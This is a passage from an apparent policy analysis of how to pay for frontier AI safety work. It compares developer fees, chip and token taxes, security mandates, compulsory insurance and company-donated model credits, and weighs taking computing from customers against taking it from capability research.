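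AI companies could easily afford similar fees. If five developers split the cost of the equipped CAISI equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. CNA puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so its fee would be about 0.14% of that.

Depending on company fees would be a bigger problem for CAISI than for the FDA, which collects them from hundreds of companies. With only five companies paying, CAISI would lose a fifth of its budget if one stopped. AI companies also submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, whereas a nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, so a charge for each test would give AI companies a reason to submit fewer models.

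An annual fee for every frontier developer, whether or not CAISI tests its models, would avoid that. Congress could also send the fees to the Treasury and set CAISI's budget separately, so that a dispute with one company would not threaten CAISI salaries, but it might then spend the fees on something else.

### A tax on chips or computing

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't propose a rate. If a processor sells for $50,000, a 1% tax would raise $500, so sales of 168,000 processors would fund the equipped CAISI for a year. xAI's Colossus cluster alone has 200,000. Raising 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, would require a 100% tax on six million processors every year. A chip tax could therefore easily fund a testing centre, but could hardly fund the spending that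 is optimal in Jones's model.

A chip tax would suit early spending because companies pay it when they buy the hardware, before they train anything on it. Revenue would grow with the industry without a new vote each year, but it would fall if chip sales slumped, so a government would need a reserve to keep paying its staff. Companies could also avoid a national tax by building data centres abroad.

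The main alternative is to tax AI companies' revenue. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models. He was thinking of people who lose their jobs to AI, but the same tax could fund security. Every $10 billion of revenue would raise $300 million. However, a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally would pay no token tax on it, though it would still pay a tax on chips.

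Under a chip tax, a hospital that buys processors to read scans would pay the same rate as a company training a frontier model, and safety research would become more expensive too. An exemption for safety research would be hard to police because, as Gan notes, cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A tax on very large training runs would be easier to administer than a general tax with a safety exemption, and would fall more directly on the companies that create the danger.

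### Security mandates

A mandate requires companies to meet a security standard at their own expense, so public money doesn't replace what they would have spent anyway. In the earlier example, the government would spend $9.6 million if it paid only for the additional protection, but if it required that protection instead, it would pay only to check that companies complied.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND report, examines how American security mandates and similar schemes work in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. In most cases, the organisers had concluded that the market alone would not produce enough security. For chemical plants, the reason was the potential harm to outsiders, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. For electricity and payment cards, the reason was that one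 careless company could endanger all the others.

Mandates can take decades to arrive. In 1965 a power failure cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded with voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable only in 2005, after an even larger blackout. Mandates can also lapse. The legal authority for the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

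A mandate still requires public money to check that organisations comply. In the early years of the American health privacy rules, officials relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many of those audited lacked basic protection for electronic records. Pentagon contractors had also vouched for their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The Pentagon now requires independent assessments for many contracts.

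The office that enforces the health privacy rules at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. Frontier AI would be much easier to supervise because there are only a handful of developers, and a small team could inspect all of them every year. But the inspectors would need to be highly skilled, since the hardest question is whether a company could resist a foreign state's hackers.

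Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to AI security. They expect mandatory standards to provide the most security and to cost the industry the most. The second option would apply only to companies that want to sell AI to the federal government. Those companies could recover some of the cost through their prices, so taxpayers would pay part of it. An industry certificate would be cheaper for companies but probably weaker, and voluntary cooperation weaker still. This ranking is a judgement, because there is too little public data on security performance to show which existing schemes worked best.

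How a government writes the standard also affects the cost. The chemical rules set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to meet them. This lets companies find cheaper methods, but inspectors then have to judge whether each plan is good enough. Detailed instructions are easier to check, but companies can end up following them just to pass inspection. Goals seem better for model weights, since attackers' methods change quickly and there are few enough plans for experts to read each one carefully.

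Small companies suffer most from fixed costs. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees say security rules keep them out of defence work. A mandate that applied only to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, although a start-up about to cross the threshold might sell itself to a larger rival to avoid the expense.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurance mandate makes companies pay for risk before an accident. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Its owners can lose at most $20 billion, so they treat the risk as costing $200 million a year. If the law made the company insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would then save it $500 million a year instead of $100 million.

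Insurance can make companies careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. They can inspect their customers, charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. In some industries they have done these things and even funded safety research. In others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information.

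Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. Companies already have a reason to avoid harming customers, who would stop buying the product, but that pressure is much weaker when the victims are people who don't buy it. Companies also tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, especially in a young industry with many optimistic founders.

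The argument also applies to research. According to Trout, AI companies do too little safety research because they have to pay large fixed costs up front and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a $40 million project would lower the expected cost of accidents by $15 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but a single insurer covering all five would have good reason to fund it, because it would expect to save $75 million in claims.

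Trout therefore recommends an insurance mandate that leads to one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude. The law would bar a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer it alone owns, since the company would still bear the risk. In a mutual, each company would have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. But the companies might also agree to be lenient with one another, so a mutual would still need a public supervisor.

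Setting the premium is the hardest part. If one expert puts the annual risk of a $100 billion accident at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, the fair annual premium is $1 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Competing insurers would be tempted to believe the lower estimate, which is one reason to prefer a single insurer. Trout has a professional interest in AI insurance because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although other organisations funded the research.

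The amount that insurance can pay out is also limited. American nuclear operators must buy private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, which together provide about $16 billion. A pool for AI might be larger, but no insurer could pay for a $5 trillion disaster, let alone human extinction. Insurance would therefore give companies no extra incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit, so it works best alongside a mandate aimed at the largest risks.

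### Credits from AI companies

AI companies can also pay in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to support Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, according to the Cabinet Office. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The credits don't need a vote in Parliament, so they can arrive faster than most other funding.

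The value of the lab's £200 million in AI credits is much less certain than that of its £100 million in cash. Suppose the lab would have spent £30 million of its own money on AI models. The first £30 million of credits frees that cash for scientists and equipment. The other £170 million buys AI use that the lab would not have paid for. If the lab values this use at a quarter of the list price, the full £200 million of credits is worth about £73 million to it.

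The cost to the companies is also unclear. A company with idle computers can honour a credit for little more than the price of electricity, but one that is short of computers loses revenue from paying customers. According to Gan, Anthropic has said that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply, so its contribution may cost it close to the full amount. Even then, £100 million would be about 1% of one year's operating expenses.

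The terms could change these figures a good deal. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office didn't say whether or when the credits expire, or how the companies will price them. If the lab could save its credits, they would become more useful as AI gets cheaper, at least for work that doesn't need the newest model. A one-year expiry would push the lab to use AI even when it didn't need to.

The credits could compromise the lab's independence. The lab will study biological risks that AI makes worse, and if it found that a donor's model could help someone build a weapon, publishing the result might endanger its next round of credits. But its first tasks are mostly ordinary biodefence, so it will not spend most of its time judging its donors. The danger would be greater if AISI, which tests the donors' models, relied on similar gifts.

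The lab's independence has some protection. It will be a non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well. Partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, should make it less dependent on any one supplier. Personal connections are harder to avoid in such a small field. Reid (2026) points out in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This connection is a good reason to publish the contract, though it is not evidence of a bad deal. A contract requiring the companies to supply the credits whatever the lab publishes would protect its independence more than another committee would.

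### Customers or capability research

Extra safety research at an AI company takes computing power as well as money. Whoever provides the money, the company has to take the computing power from something else. The company can serve its customers less or slow its research into more capable models. In the 18-month scenario described earlier, Gan measures both options by the services customers lose for each unit of danger removed.

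Slowing capability research gives researchers more time to learn before each dangerous ability arrives, but it also leaves society exposed for longer to the abilities that already exist. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, so a unit of computing taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than the same unit taken from customers.

Customers still pay when capability research slows, because better models reach them later. They also wait longer for the computers that the company no longer needs for research once development ends. The answer depends on how many of those computers can then serve customers. The calculation starts from a company that already gives 14.8% of its computing to safety and 35.2% to customers, with the rest going to capability research. Slowing research is the better choice if

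√(c / 0.352) − 1 < 0.34

where *c* is the customers' share after development ends. The left-hand side is the proportion by which finishing increases the value of services. It is below 0.34 when *c* is below about 63.5%, which is Gan's threshold.

If customers can use all the freed computers, their share rises to 95% and finishing makes services 64% more valuable. Customers then lose a lot from delay, so they should give up the computing instead. If the freed computers are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45% and finishing makes services only 13% more valuable. Customers then lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some of its share.

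The table shows how the threshold moves when Gan changes one assumption. A higher threshold favours slowing research. Above 95%, slowing research is the better choice however many computers customers can use.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of computing, not 50% | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% | 97.4% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, not 50% | 116.0% |
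| Customers can lose three times as many services | 106.5% |
| Doubling services makes them 68% more valuable, not 41% | 42.9% |
| Doubling services makes them only 19% more valuable | 239.9% |
| Development takes 9 or 36 months, not 18 | About 61% |

A company that already devotes most of its computing to capability research loses little speed when it gives up one percentage point of that share. If most safety learning comes from studying existing models, extra time is worth more than extra computing. Customers who have already lost a lot will feel the loss of the next unit more. The threshold depends on these three factors but not on the starting probability of catastrophe.

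Slowing research becomes the better choice in every case once research's starting share of computing spending passes 64%. Anthropic's accounts suggest it may have passed that point. At most 27% of its computing spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. However, the rest includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025. Early estimates of how customers respond to prices imply that extra services lose value quickly, which also favours slowing research. These estimates may not hold over longer periods.

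For a modest safety programme, who gives up computing matters less than when. At the baseline limit on customers' losses, the best schedule that takes computing only from customers leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. The reduction can reach 8.5 points if capability research starts with 65% of computing and customers cannot use the freed computers.

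A rule that only required more computing for safety would let the company choose which other uses to cut, and a company in a race would probably protect its other research. If a government wanted the company to cut that research, it would have to limit training directly. Companies' promises are not enough. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

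### Which money suits which work

The table lists a main source of money for each kind of security work. Where a fee, tax or mandate needs a new law, general taxation would have to pay for the first years of the work.

| Security work | Who should pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research that anyone can use | Taxpayers, perhaps with help from a chip tax | No company can charge everyone who benefits |
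| Emergency staff and reserve experts | Taxpayers | The money must still be there if an AI company fails |
| Secret tests of what an enemy could do | Taxpayers | The work has no commercial buyer and needs independence from companies |
| Routine tests of frontier models | Developers, through fixed annual fees | Developers create the need for testing, and a fixed fee does not discourage them from submitting models |
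| Protecting model weights | Developers, under a mandate | It avoids paying for security they would buy anyway, though the state must pay for inspectors |
| Compensation for large accidents | Developers, through compulsory insurance | Premiums can reward care before anyone is harmed, up to the limit of the policy |
| Computing for safety research inside companies | Customers or capability research, depending on how the company uses its computers | Slowing research costs customers little if it already uses most of the computing or if they could not use what it frees |
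| Defences for hospitals and power grids | Taxpayers for public bodies, owners for private ones | Owners benefit directly, but one weak network can endanger others |
| Biodefence research that uses AI | Taxpayers, with company credits as an extra | Credits arrive quickly but cannot pay scientists |
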